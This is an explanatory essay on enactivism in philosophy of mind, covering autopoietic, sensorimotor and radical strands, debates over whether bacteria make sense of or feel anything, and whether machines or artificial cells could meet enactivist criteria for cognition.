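# Autopoietic, sensorimotor and radical enactivism on life, mind and machines

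## What enactivism is and how it divided into three strands

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science on which an embodied agent's active engagement with its environment constitutes its mind. On these views, when a person catches a ball, the looking and moving are themselves the mental activity, which involves the body and the surroundings as well as the brain. The person does not first build a picture of the scene in the head and then act on it. Enactivism belongs to a wider movement called 4E cognition, after the claims that cognition is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *4E Cognition*, philosophers and psychologists advanced all four claims against the idea that cognition happens mainly in the head.

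Enactivists disagree about which things can have minds, and in particular about whether an agent has to be alive. Much of the disagreement arose because three groups of authors started with different questions.

### The view that enactivists opposed

In the mid-1980s most cognitive scientists were cognitivists. They explained intelligence by inner states that represent features of the world and rules for turning one state into another. To explain how a traveller finds the station, a cognitivist would propose an inner state that represents the station's position, another that represents the traveller's own, and a computation that uses both to select a left turn. Such states have content, meaning that they represent the world as being a certain way and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. If the station has moved, the traveller's representation of its position is inaccurate.

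This view takes the digital computer as its model. A computer handles symbols by their physical form alone, but a programmer can write its rules so that every step respects what the symbols mean. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in *Introduction: The Varieties of Enactivism*, trace part of the view's appeal to two results in logic. Gottlob Frege showed that formal rules can capture a broad class of valid inferences, and Alan Turing showed that a machine can follow any such set of rules. If thinking is inference, then a machine can think, and a brain may be such a machine.

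By around 1990 the programme had run into trouble. Its models did well on narrow tasks but broke down outside them. They had particular difficulty with things people do without effort, such as controlling a limb or recognising an object. Philosophers also could not agree on what makes an inner state represent anything. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they tell this history from the enactivist side. The breakdown outside narrow tasks was a failure of the symbolic programs of the time, but a better program would not solve the problem of representation.

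Other researchers were meanwhile working without detailed inner models. The psychologist James Gibson argued that animals perceive opportunities for action directly, by moving about and looking. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots out of simple subsystems, with no central model of the room. Each subsystem linked sensing directly to movement and could inhibit the others. One robot, Herbert, moved around the laboratories, picked up empty drink cans and took them to a bin.

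### *The Embodied Mind* and its definition

The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch drew these developments together in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) and gave the alternative its name. Thompson (2017) recalls that the concept of enaction came out of several years of collaboration, first with Varela and then also with Rosch. They used the word to mean bringing forth a world through embodied action, as opposed to a brain grasping a world that exists independently of it.

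Their definition has two points, which Ward and colleagues quote in full. The first is that "perception consists in perceptually guided action". Someone crossing a stream on stepping stones looks in order to place each foot, and each step changes what there is to see, which guides the next step. A cognitivist divides this loop into input, inner model and output, whereas the enactive definition treats the whole loop as perceiving.

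The second point is that cognitive structures "emerge from the recurrent sensorimotor patterns that allow action to be perceptually guided". A cognitive structure here is any lasting organisation in how a creature deals with things, such as a skill or a category. After many crossings, for example, the walker sees at a glance which stones will hold. A cognitivist would explain this skill by a stored description of good stones, whereas Varela, Thompson and Rosch would explain it by the history of crossings and the habits of looking and stepping that formed through them. Ward and colleagues give this point priority because it offers a replacement for inner representations.

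*The Embodied Mind* also drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and on Buddhist meditation, to develop a science of mind that could learn from disciplined attention to experience. It proposed a middle way between the view that the world is fixed in advance and the mind mirrors it, and the view that the mind makes the world up. Using colour as its main example, it argued that colours neither exist independently of the creatures that perceive them nor are private items inside those creatures.

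In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson (2005) divides the enactive approach into five ideas. First, living beings are autonomous agents that generate and maintain their own identities. Second, the nervous system also generates its own patterns of activity, and it creates meaning rather than processing information as a computer does. Third, cognition is a form of embodied action. Fourth, a creature's own make-up and activity bring forth the world it deals with. Fifth, experience is central to any understanding of the mind and needs careful study in its own right. Later enactivists accepted some of these ideas without the rest.

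### Three groups of authors and their questions

One group, now called autopoietic enactivists, started from the idea about living beings and asked what makes anything, even a single cell, a cognitive agent. Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana had already introduced the term autopoiesis for the organisation of a system, such as a cell, that continually produces its own components and boundary. *The Embodied Mind* does not use this term and instead uses the wider notion of autonomy, a form of organisation in which processes depend on one another so as to form and sustain a unity. The main texts are a 1997 paper by Varela, a 2002 paper by Varela and Andreas Weber, a 2005 paper by Ezequiel Di Paolo, and Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007). Di Paolo added the requirement of adaptivity, a system's capacity to monitor and regulate its own state and its relation to its surroundings before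 it reaches the limits of its viability. Autopoietic enactivists hold that such a system engages in sense-making, which means that it regulates its interactions according to what is good or bad for its own continuation. They therefore accept strong life–mind continuity, the thesis that the organisation distinctive of mind is an enriched form of the organisation distinctive of life.

Sensorimotor enactivism came out of research on vision. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist O'Regan and the philosopher Noë asked what visual experience is and why seeing differs from hearing or touching. Most researchers assumed that the brain builds an internal representation of the scene and that activity in this representation produces the experience. O'Regan and Noë objected that even if scientists found a brain rhythm that always accompanied conscious seeing,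 they would still have to explain why it produced any experience. They proposed instead that seeing is a way of exploring the world, by a perceiver who has mastered the relevant sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory stimulation changes as the perceiver or the objects move. For example, blinking blanks the image on the retina but doesn't affect a sound, while turning the head changes the interval between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. They argued that such differences make seeing unlike hearing, and that the senses need no special essence to explain how they differ, just as horse riding needs none to explain why it feels different from riding a motorcycle.

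Susan Hurley's *Consciousness in Action* (1998), Noë's *Action in Perception* (2004) and a 2011 book by O'Regan belong to the sensorimotor strand. Most of its authors say little about metabolism or the continuity of life and mind. Noë offers the sensorimotor theory as an account of perceptual experience and leaves some preconditions of consciousness to the autopoietic side, whereas O'Regan means it to cover consciousness in general.

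Daniel Hutto launched radical enactivism in 2005 as a correction to O'Regan and Noë, whose appeal to a perceiver's *knowledge* of sensorimotor contingencies seemed to him at odds with the enactivist rejection of inner representation. He developed it in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) with Erik Myin, who had earlier written on the sensorimotor theory with O'Regan. They ask how to explain cognition without content. They argue that nobody has explained in natural terms how an organism's states come to represent the world truly or falsely, and they infer that the most basic minds do without such states. In their view, the history that shaped an organism's responses is enough to direct a basic mind at things in the world, and content arrives later, with language and shared social practices. A review of *Evolving Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews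 observes that the book, which Hutto and Myin advertise as their positive account, still proceeds largely by criticising and amending other people's theories. This fits their aim, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Enactivism* describes as identifying a minimal core of theses that could withstand argument, rather than founding a new brand of enactivism.

Because the questions differ, an answer to one can leave the others open. Someone who knows why a bacterium counts as an agent does not yet know why red looks the way it does. Hurley and Noë tried to explain why a perceiver's experience is one way rather than another, and took for granted that the perceiver has experience. Hutto and Myin restrict what any such explanation may appeal to. In *Enactivism*, a seminar summary, Ward questions the reach of the first two approaches. For the autopoietic approach, Ward questions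 whether simple biological structures suffice for cognition, since people usually connect the word with reasoning about absent things. For the sensorimotor approach, Ward questions whether a theory built for perception extends to anything else.

### Cognition, sentience and perceptual consciousness

Whether a machine could have a mind is several questions, about cognition, sentience and perceptual consciousness. Enactivists use "cognition" broadly, to mean the activity by which an agent deals with its surroundings, including finding food as well as recognising a face. Sentience is the capacity to feel, above all to have states that feel good or bad, such as hunger, fatigue or pain, though some writers use the word for any conscious experience. Perceptual consciousness is the felt experience of perceiving something, as in seeing, hearing or touching. A patient lying awake with toothache in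 a dark, silent room feels pain but sees and hears nothing. Thompson makes a related distinction, connecting sentience with the body's regulation of itself, as in being hungry or sated, and perception with the way an animal's movements and sensations depend on one another.

An enactivist can attribute cognition or awareness to something without holding that it feels or suffers. In a 2022 paper quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stapleton points out that autopoietic enactivists need not think that a bacterium *experiences* the value that things have for it. A bacterium could then be a cognitive agent and feel nothing. For O'Regan and Noë, visual awareness requires that "a creature (or a machine for that matter)" exercise its mastery of sensorimotor contingencies and use that exercise in thought and planning. This requirement doesn't involve hunger, pain or being alive, so a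 machine might meet it and be unable to suffer. Whether the machine would also have the felt experience of seeing is disputed. O'Regan and Noë think that awareness in their sense, together with the contingencies that make vision visual, accounts for nearly everything in the character of seeing, and their critics disagree.

### Constitutive and enabling conditions

Cognitivists can agree that a mind needs a body and an environment. Enactivists make a stronger claim, which rests on the distinction between constitutive and enabling conditions. A constitutive condition is part of what a thing is, while an enabling condition only helps bring it about. Hitting the ball over the net is constitutive of a tennis match, because without it the players would be playing a different game or no game. Floodlights enable a match at night. Breathing is also only an enabling condition, even though no human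 match could go on without it, because two robots could play tennis without breathing.

Sensorimotor enactivists claim that skilled exploration is part of seeing itself, whereas a cognitivist might grant only that eye movements supply the brain with useful data. The same distinction between constituting and enabling determines how much metabolism matters. If metabolism is constitutive of mind, a battery cannot replace it, but if it only enables mind, something else might. Every mind known so far belongs to a living thing, but this does not settle whether metabolism is constitutive, just as the fact that all tennis players breathe does not make breathing part of tennis.

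### Four cases

Enactivists' favourite example is a bacterium in water where the concentration of sucrose rises in one direction. In Thompson's description, it tumbles about until it hits on an orientation that increases its exposure to the sugar, then swims forward by rotating its propeller-like flagella. Receptors in its membrane detect the sugar. The bacterium's movement and sensing therefore depend on each other, and the sugar it reaches feeds the processes that rebuild its membrane and the rest of the cell.

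The missile guidance example comes from O'Regan and Noë. When the missile turns left, the image of the target aircraft shifts to the right, and when it slows down, the image shrinks. A working system adjusts to these changes, and O'Regan and Noë describe it as "tuned to" the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking aircraft. In a faulty system, the camera still registers the target, but the system doesn't use the signal properly. They add that mastery of these contingencies makes sense only relative to a purpose. The same equipment in a fairground ride would need to make scary lunges that would ruin a real pursuit. Thompson compared the guidance system with the bacterium to ask what organisation a sensorimotor system needs before it counts as an agent.

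Engineers tuned the missile before it flew, but a robot can learn regularities for itself. It moves, records how its sensor readings change after each kind of movement, and uses the results to choose its next move. Ward and colleagues cite the robot controllers of Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel, which use sensorimotor knowledge in this general way. Maye and Engel implemented that knowledge as representations, so even a robot built on sensorimotor principles may contain what enactivists set out to do without. The robot's past shapes what it does, but its activity does not produce its motors or casing.

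The last case is a thought experiment about a laboratory-made cell. Suppose chemists assembled, from off-the-shelf molecules, a droplet that took in nutrients, built its own membrane and inner machinery from them, and fell apart once the supply ran out. Like the bacterium, it would produce its own parts, but it would have no ancestors, and natural selection would not have shaped its responses to sugar.

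## Autopoietic enactivism and the minds of living things

Autopoietic enactivists would count the laboratory-made cell as a living thing with a very simple mind if it could regulate itself as well as rebuild itself. It would not matter to them that the cell had no ancestors or that chemists helped make it, because they look at how a system's processes depend on one another. They argue that one form of dependence makes some things good and others bad for the system itself.

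Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) find the name "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading, because the view's main ideas extend Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis and perhaps depart from it. The largest departure concerns value. In the original theory, only an observer could call something good or bad for a cell, whereas later enactivists locate that value in the cell's own activity. Most objections to their view concern this claim.

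### Self-production, boundary and precariousness

Maturana and Varela distinguished a system's organisation, the relations that make it a system of a given kind, from its structure, the components that realise those relations at a particular time. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, gives the example of Bessie, a calf that grew into a milk cow. Her structure changed, but she had the organisation of a living thing throughout. Because the theory defines life by its organisation, many different chemical structures could in principle realise it.

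The definition of autopoiesis has two conditions, which Di Paolo later named self-production and self-distinction. A self-producing network of processes makes components whose interactions regenerate the network. A self-distinguishing network sets itself apart from its surroundings as a unity. A bacterium meets both conditions. Its metabolism breaks down sugar and uses the energy and the fragments to build enzymes and stretches of membrane. The enzymes carry out the metabolism, while the membrane keeps them and their raw materials close enough to react. If the reactions stopped, the membrane would decay, and if the membrane burst, the ingredients would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

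Enactivists call such a network operationally closed, meaning that every process in it enables at least one other process in the network and depends on at least one other. The network can still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, as the bacterium does when it takes in sugar and expels waste.

The bacterium's processes are also precarious. Thompson means that each process would tend to run down if it were removed from the network, even if the physical conditions were otherwise the same. Unlike a boulder, which can last for centuries without doing anything, a bacterium lasts only while it keeps working. Enactivists call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious. The living cell is their standard example, but they also consider the immune system and insect colonies as candidates.

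Precariousness matters to the argument because it gives the bacterium something to lose. Its network falls apart beyond certain limits of temperature, acidity, energy supply and so on, which enactivists call its viability boundary. This boundary follows from the bacterium's own make-up, whereas an alarm clock that runs slow is defective only because somebody wants to know the time.

### Di Paolo's argument for adaptivity

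In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argued roughly that the bacterium already has norms, since whatever keeps it going is good for it and whatever destroys it is bad. They held that a system that produces itself thereby affirms itself, so anything it meets attracts or repels it.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that autopoiesis alone cannot support this conclusion, because a system either is autopoietic or is not, with no degrees in between. Suppose that a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units, and that the store has dropped from 80 units to 30. The cell is equally autopoietic at both levels. An observer who knows the limit can see that the cell's situation has become worse, but the definition of autopoiesis does not imply that the cell itself treats 30 differently from 80. Its only norm would be to stay alive, and it could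 not respond to breaking that norm because it would already be dead. Maturana's early account of cognition had the same limitation. He defined a cell's cognitive domain as all the interactions it can enter without losing its identity, and this definition does not rank the interactions within the domain.

Di Paolo therefore made adaptivity a separate requirement. The system itself has to detect whether it is moving towards or away from its viability boundary, and respond accordingly. The cell in the example would respond to the fall in its energy store at 50 or 30, perhaps by moving elsewhere or using less energy. Its responses depend on where it is heading as well as on whether it is still alive, so its circumstances can be better or worse for it by degrees.

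Synthetic vesicles give another reason to separate the two requirements. Thompson regards these tiny membrane-bound droplets, whose membranes catalyse their own production, as possible forerunners of cells. They satisfy Maturana and Varela's two conditions, but they have no metabolism inside and do not direct their behaviour towards anything around them. On the revised theory, a system is an individual living thing if and only if it is autopoietic and adaptive.

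### Sense-making in a bacterium

Bacteria are the simplest known systems with both properties. A bacterium tumbles when it detects that there is less sugar or that it is nearing a repellent, so the same swimming and tumbling take it towards sugar and away from repellents.

Thompson counts this behaviour as adaptive partly because it depends on the cell's metabolism. If the receptors steered the cell in the same way whatever the state of its metabolism, the swimming would still be useful, but the cell would not be regulating its movements according to its own condition. Enactivists would then need to find adaptivity in some other process, such as a change in the rate at which the cell burns sugar.

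Weber and Varela use the sugar to explain how meaning arises. Sucrose has certain physical properties whether or not any bacterium is present, but it is food only for something that can use it to sustain itself. They separate an organism's environment, the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is the environment as it bears on the organism's continued existence. A dissolved substance that has no effect on the bacterium belongs to its environment but not its world. The organism doesn't invent its world, however, because it can only exploit regularities that exist, such as sugar's tendency to spread out in a gradient and its ability to cross a membrane.

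When the bacterium turns towards more sugar because sugar helps it survive, it is engaged in sense-making, a term that goes back to Varela. Thompson (2011) took the title of *Living Ways of Sense Making* from a talk Varela gave at Stanford in 1981. "Sense" here means both significance and direction, as the French word *sens* does. The bacterium's behaviour involves both, since the sugar matters to it and it moves towards the sugar.

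Thompson holds that a system has cognition if, and only if, it is autonomous and makes sense of its world, and he regards this claim as central to the enactive approach. On this view, the bacterium is a cognitive agent, although it has no inner description of the sugar that could be true or false. Its cognition consists in establishing what is relevant to it. Hutto and Myin also reject inner descriptions but object to talk of sense and significance.

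Strong life–mind continuity follows if this pattern also holds for more complex creatures. Maturana held that a nervous system widens the range of interactions open to an organism that already has cognition. Weber and Varela argue that an animal's many-celled body is not a larger autopoietic unit built from smaller ones, because it does not construct itself as a cell does. Instead, it acquires its identity as a sense-maker through the organisation of its nervous system. So even within the autopoietic strand, the step from a bacterium to a dog involves a new kind of autonomy as well as more of the old kind.

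### Knowing life from the inside

Weber and Varela support this derivation with a second argument, which begins from human experience. Its background is Immanuel Kant's view that people cannot make sense of a living thing without regarding it as a natural purpose. Kant attributed this to the limits of the human intellect, and he doubted that a "Newton of the grassblade" would ever explain life by mechanism alone. Many modern biologists similarly treat purposes as a convenient way to describe what natural selection has produced. Weber and Varela wanted to show that organisms really have purposes.

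They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had begun to develop his account of metabolism in the 1950s. Jonas observed that an organism keeps its identity by exchanging its matter. If it came to consist of a fixed collection of particles, it would be dead. It doesn't depend on any particular matter but always needs more, and Jonas called its resulting interest in its own existence "concern". He meant a feature of the whole way a self-producing thing exists, not a passing thought or feeling.

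Jonas explained how anyone can recognise such concern by saying that "life can only be known by life". Physics and chemistry describe every molecule in the bacterium without mentioning purposes. Jonas thought that even a God who knew only the laws of physics and chemistry would fail to pick out the bacterium as an individual that strives for anything. People can do so because they are living bodies themselves, with their own experience of hunger, effort and the wish to go on living. Through that experience, they understand what they see when a bacterium swims away from a harmful chemical. Thompson used the same principle in *Mind in Life* and calls it transcendental, meaning that it concerns what has to be the case for something to appear to us as living at all.

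This is a plausible account of how people come to see purpose in nature, but it is less clear that it shows the purposes are there. Weber and Varela reply that people cannot deny purposes without denying their own status as beings who want things, but a critic can grant human purposes and still doubt bacterial ones. People have also seen purposes in rivers and storms. To distinguish recognizing a purpose from projecting one, an enactivist has to point to something in the organism, most obviously the adaptive self-production in the first argument. The appeal to experience therefore adds little independent support. Thompson concedes part of this, describing the Jonasian reasoning as an argument about what makes life intelligible in advance of science and accepting that it cannot settle a scientific question such as whether a bacterium senses its own movement.

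Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), who also defend biological purpose, recommend a "Hegelian stance" on the purposes internal to organisms as a better reference point for this kind of enactivism.

### Whether a closed loop can point at anything

Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward deny that the organisation of living things gives them purposes. In *Living Systems* (2015), they compare the enactive approach with Maturana's theory, which has the same starting point but nearly the opposite conclusion.

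Thompson and Maturana both start from the loop in which an animal's sensing and moving depend on each other. Thompson took from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty the observation that nobody can say which came first. An observer may describe the loop as starting with a stimulus and ending with a response, but the loop itself has no beginning or end. Maturana also concluded that it has no inside or outside. In his view, the environment is just one of the links through which the loop closes, and only an observer, who stands in that part of the loop, singles it out as what the animal is dealing with. Thompson concluded instead that closure produces a self with a world that matters to it.

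Villalobos and Ward side with Maturana and use a drawing to explain why. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no starting point, end or direction. If the organisation of a living thing resembles a circle, its directedness towards the world must come from something else.

They anticipate the reply that a bacterium interacts with some parts of its surroundings and not others, and that this selectivity gives sugar its significance. A candle flame is selective too, since it depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon. The flame and the surrounding air also change each other. Yet nobody thinks that oxygen is valuable to the flame or that the flame seeks it. If neither closure nor selectivity creates purpose on its own, enactivists need to explain why the two together would.

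They also question the contrast between living things and machines. Thompson contrasts a cell, which determines itself, with a bank machine, which people control from outside. According to Maturana, however, every physical system determines its own changes, so self-determination in this sense cannot distinguish living things from non-living ones. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the recorder's construction determines what happens next, just as a cell's construction determines how it responds to sugar.

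Enactivists have two replies, both drawing on parts of their theory that Villalobos and Ward leave aside. One is that although the loop of sensing and moving may contain no boundary between organism and environment, the cell's network of production creates one by building the membrane. This reply works better for cells than for Thompson's claim that a nervous system produces a "sensorimotor self" by closure, since a nervous system doesn't build a membrane around the animal.

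The other reply concerns adaptivity, which the paper expressly does not examine. Di Paolo's account of agency rests on an asymmetry in which organism and environment influence each other, but only the organism adjusts the exchange according to how it is faring. The bacterium changes course when its prospects worsen, whereas a flame running out of oxygen shrinks and goes out without doing anything about the shortage. An enactivist can therefore explain why the combination of regulation and precarious self-production matters. Regulation gives the activity a direction, and precarious self-production gives the system its own reason to regulate. A thermostat regulates a temperature on which its existence doesn't depend, and a flame depends on its surroundings but doesn't regulate them.

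I think this answers the candle example. It will not persuade someone who shares Maturana's outlook, because adaptive regulation is also a physical process determined by its structure, and such a person can describe it fully without mentioning reasons or value. Villalobos and Ward claim only that closure and selective interaction do not justify that use of purposive language in biology, not that they have refuted it, and on this narrower point they seem to be right.

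### Avoiding death and wanting more

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Nathaniel Barrett accepts the enactivist claim that living things have norms, but argues that the precise definitions yield only prohibitions. A system that values its own persistence has grounds to reject whatever threatens that persistence, but no grounds to prefer one survivable state to another. If a bacterium can live equally securely in two pools, the definitions don't make the richer pool better.

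*The Embodied Mind* deliberately accepted this restriction. The book opposed the idea that evolution pushes organisms towards an optimum, and held that anything good enough to survive is allowed. Weber and Varela later described life as affirming itself, and Barrett finds it unclear whether they had abandoned the older view. Barrett thinks adaptivity does not remove the difficulty. An adaptive system that recovers from a disturbance may end up with a better arrangement than before, but it was aiming only at recovery, so the improvement is luck. Enactivists also cannot simply add positive goals. These seem incompatible with autonomy, presumably because a goal beyond continued existence would need a source other than the system's own self-maintenance.

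A defender can answer that adaptivity does rank states within the safe range, since a bacterium that moves up a nutrient gradient while still well supplied is increasing its margin of safety. But a larger margin is valuable here only as protection against a later shortage, so adaptivity is still ranking states by danger. Jonas helps somewhat, since he insisted that mere duration is too thin a standard for life and that the question is what endures. Weber and Varela quote him on this point but don't explain how a cell could value one way of enduring over another.

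Di Paolo and his colleagues have instead proposed that one organism can contain several autonomous selves, some of them made up of habits, and that each has its own norms. This allows a person to care about things that have little to do with survival. Barrett agrees that the proposal enriches the account, but points out that each of these selves still values only its own persistence. Thompson acknowledged in 2022 that Barrett's 2017 article raises important and complicated questions about value, but set them aside.

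The objection barely affects the claim about the bacterium, since avoiding danger is enough for something to be bad for it. It is a bigger problem for strong life–mind continuity, because curiosity, play and enjoyment are central to human minds. If these cannot develop from the norms of a cell, then the organisation of life contributes less to the organisation of mind than the thesis requires.

### Metabolism and microbes

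Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, argue that biological research on metabolism and on the microbes that live with a host fits badly with autopoietic theory's concepts of self-production, autonomy and operational closure. They take this research to show dependence on others and symbiosis in development, evolution and cognition. They recommend that enactivists moderate their commitment to autopoietic theory and work out how to combine their holistic explanations with the more reductive ones that biologists use.

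Gut bacteria are an example of this difficulty. They break down parts of a person's food that the person's own cells can't digest, and those cells use the products. On this picture, the human body needs help to produce itself. Enactivists can point out that operational closure requires only that each process in the network both support and depend on others in it, not that the network be independent. Gut bacteria may meet this condition, since they feed their host and live on what the host eats. They would then belong to the network, and the unity that maintains itself would be the person together with the microbes.

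This answer creates a problem for the argument, which was meant to identify an individual for whom things are good or bad by pointing to a network that produces its own boundary. If the network runs through several organisms, it is harder to say whose norms are at issue, particularly where the interests of host and microbe conflict. The problem is less serious for a single free-living bacterium than for the animals to which enactivists want to extend their account.

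### Why sense-making does not establish feeling

Nothing so far shows that a bacterium feels anything, although some supporters of the view have come close to saying that it does. Weber and Varela wrote of a "subjective dimension" in even the simplest organisms. Varela had been more cautious in 1987, in a conversation with the Dalai Lama. He was willing to call an amoeba sentient in the sense that it seeks some things and avoids others, but he did not think it was conscious of pain or pleasure.

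In his 2022 paper, Thompson asks whether the enactive account of life implies that all organisms are sentient, where sentience involves feelings that are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. He sets out how an enactive argument for that conclusion would go. Adaptive autonomy is sufficient for sense-making, and a living cell is the minimal molecular form of adaptive autonomy. Sense-making implies motivation, which means feeling drawn to some things and repelled by others, and it implies corresponding pleasant or unpleasant affect. All living things would therefore be sentient.

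Thompson rejects the step from sense-making to motivation and affect. Purposive action doesn't require feeling, even though people usually feel drawn or repelled when they act for a purpose. The idea of a bacterium that steers by its own needs but feels nothing is not contradictory. Nor is feeling the best explanation of how bacteria behave, as long as biologists can explain their swimming without it. Thompson adds that if autonomy and sense-making were enough for sentience, immune systems and insect colonies might also have to count as sentient individuals, which hardly anyone believes.

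Thompson considers several attempts to close the gap. Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that flexible behaviour is impossible without sentience, and that the first cells needed flexible behaviour to survive in a changing environment. Thompson sees no reason why adaptive self-production couldn't provide this flexibility on its own. Reber and Baluška also point out that anaesthetics, which make people unconscious, stop some single-celled organisms from responding to stimuli. This would be good evidence if anaesthetics acted specifically on sentience, but critics reply that the drugs affect cells in many ways.

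The opposite view, that only animals are sentient, is not much better supported. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson tentatively restricted sentience to animals with nervous systems, but he no longer finds any of his three reasons compelling. One was that a creature can feel something only if it can also form intentions about it. He now thinks this confused having a feeling with being able to recognise it as one's own. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that bacteria's ability to evaluate stimuli and coordinate movements is no sign of feeling, because humans and other animals do both unconsciously. Thompson replies that unconscious processes in a conscious animal are a poor guide to an organism with a wholly different form of life.

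He concludes that the arguments on both sides are inconclusive, but thinks it legitimate to assume that sense-making brings feeling with it and to see whether the assumption leads to useful models and experiments. The disagreement has continued. According to *Living and Experiencing Response to Commentaries*, Reber, Baluška and Miller in 2022 and Meincke in 2023 clearly endorsed the view that there is no life without sentience.

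### Which systems fail the test

The argument rules out systems that do not produce and sustain themselves. This clearly excludes the missile guidance system, because engineers built it, its components do not rebuild one another, and a missed target is a failure by the engineers' standards. The robot that learns how its sensor readings change with its movements is a less clear case, because its own activity shapes its later behaviour. But it doesn't make the motors and circuits it learns with. If engineers also programmed it to return to a charger when its battery ran low, it would regulate a quantity it needs to operate, which looks like adaptivity. Yet with a dead battery, it could sit in a cupboard for a year and work again after a recharge, whereas a bacterium whose metabolism had stopped for good would fall apart.

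If the reasoning from self-production to sense-making succeeds, it shows that living things have minds of a simple kind, but not that nothing else could have a mind. To rule these machines out, enactivists also need the other half of Thompson's formula, that autonomous sense-making is *necessary* for cognition. Their main ground for it is that they see no other way in which things could matter to a system itself. The condition requires autonomy, which is broader than autopoiesis, so a machine that did not metabolise might still meet it if some other activity of the machine, such as a set of habits, sustained itself under precarious conditions.

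An artificial cell would pass if it took in nutrients, built its own membrane and machinery, and changed its behaviour when its supplies began to run short. The droplet in the earlier thought experiment already does the first two, so it would need only the third. It would not have to reproduce, because Maturana and Varela treated reproduction as a later elaboration, reasoning that a self-producing individual must exist before anything can be copied. Other theorists of minimal life disagree. Tibor Gánti's chemoton theory counts reproduction and the transmission of information among the basic capacities of life, so a droplet that could not reproduce would not meet its criteria.

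Whether such a cell would feel anything is as open a question as whether the bacterium does. Thompson does not discuss the sentience of robots, but he suggests that sentience is sufficient for sense-making, since things have significance for a creature to the extent that they feel a certain way to it. If so, a robot that felt pain would have things matter to it without any metabolism, and it would be a counterexample to the claim that only autonomous systems make sense of things. An enactivist therefore cannot use that claim to prove that the robot makes sense of nothing and so feels nothing.

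## Sensorimotor enactivism and perception as a skill

The autopoietic account is about how things come to matter to a living being. O'Regan and Noë say more about why red looks different from green, and why seeing either is nothing like hearing a sound.

### How movement distinguishes the senses

O'Regan and Noë introduce their idea with a story about engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster mixes up the connections in the control cable, so the screens and dials no longer make sense and the levers no longer do what they used to. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons and watching what changes. If one lever makes a whole group of lights shift together across the panel, the lever probably turns a camera and the lights probably carry its signal.

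O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain faces the same problem as the engineers, because nothing about a nerve impulse itself makes it visual or auditory. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller attributed the difference between the senses to the nerve pathways, and many scientists still hold some version of his view. O'Regan and Noë object that this identifies the pathways without explaining why activity in one of them should be like seeing. They instead attribute the difference to the patterns of change that movement produces in each sense.

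Some of these patterns depend on the sense organ. When the eye rotates, the image shifts and distorts according to the curve of the retina. When the body moves forward, the image expands. Colour receptors are dense at the centre of the retina and sparse towards its edge, so glancing away from something changes the information the eye receives about its colour. These contingencies hold for anything a person looks at, and O'Regan and Noë use them to explain what makes seeing visual.

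Other patterns depend on the object and explain differences within one sense. A coin projects a circle from the front and an ellipse when someone tilts it, whereas a ball projects a circle from every side. People who gained sight late in life had to learn such patterns. One patient described by the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically when it turned. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo as it or the viewer moved. People can also explore the same object by touch, but touch has no point of view, and how the object feels doesn't depend on the lighting.

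They treat colour in the same way. A yellowish pigment covers the centre of the retina and absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength light, so when someone looks away from a red patch, its light reaches the receptors with a different balance of wavelengths. It also falls on a different mixture of receptors. O'Regan and Noë identify the experience of red with exploring the patch in a way that is attuned to such changes, including those that occur when the patch moves into different light.

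### The straight line and the tomato

Suppose someone looks at the middle of a long horizontal line and then looks up. The line now falls on different receptors and forms a curve on the flattened-out retina. On the usual account, the brain has to correct this distortion for the line to still look straight. O'Regan and Noë propose that straightness is already available in what happens when the eye moves along the line. The line's image stays on the same receptors, so the stimulation doesn't change, whereas moving along a wavy line would change it.

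This would be true even if the nerve fibres from the eye were in a random order. If the line stimulates receptors 4, 17 and 52, their signals arrive at scattered places in the brain. After the eye moves along the line, the same receptors still send signals to the same places. The perceiver can therefore detect straightness without a straight pattern anywhere in the brain. The argument assumes a uniform line with no visible ends, since an end coming into view would change the stimulation.

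In *Action in Perception*, Noë gives the example of someone looking at a tomato. They see it as a whole, bulky thing, although light reaches the eye only from the side that faces them. Noë explains this by the viewer's practical grasp of how the tomato's appearance would change if they moved, rather than by the brain adding the missing half to an internal model. A step to the left, for example, would bring a little more of the left side into view and hide a little of the right. The viewer experiences the back as present because they can bring it into view by moving.

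O'Regan and Noë have to explain why this doesn't make everything visible, since a person can also get to a tomato in a closed box by opening the lid. They answer that the link between movement and stimulation must be the kind typical of vision. Blinking interrupts the view of a tomato on the table, and small head movements reveal or hide parts of it, but neither changes the person's access to the tomato in the box. A tomato partly behind a cup is an intermediate case, and people do say they see it.

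### What it takes to master a contingency

O'Regan and Noë treat mastery as practical knowledge, though Hutto objects to any appeal to knowledge in this account. Most people could not describe how the look of a curved surface should change as they move past it, but they notice at once when the changes are wrong, for instance on the first day with new glasses or when looking into a fish tank.

A perceiver must also be exercising the mastery at the time. Someone who knows how tomatoes look from all sides doesn't see one until they apply that knowledge to what is in front of them. This requirement seems to conflict with experiments in which people recognise pictures shown too briefly for them to move their eyes, since an eye movement takes about 150 milliseconds to begin. In the psychologist Mary Potter's experiments, observers could pick out a target from a series in which a new picture appeared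 every 125 milliseconds.

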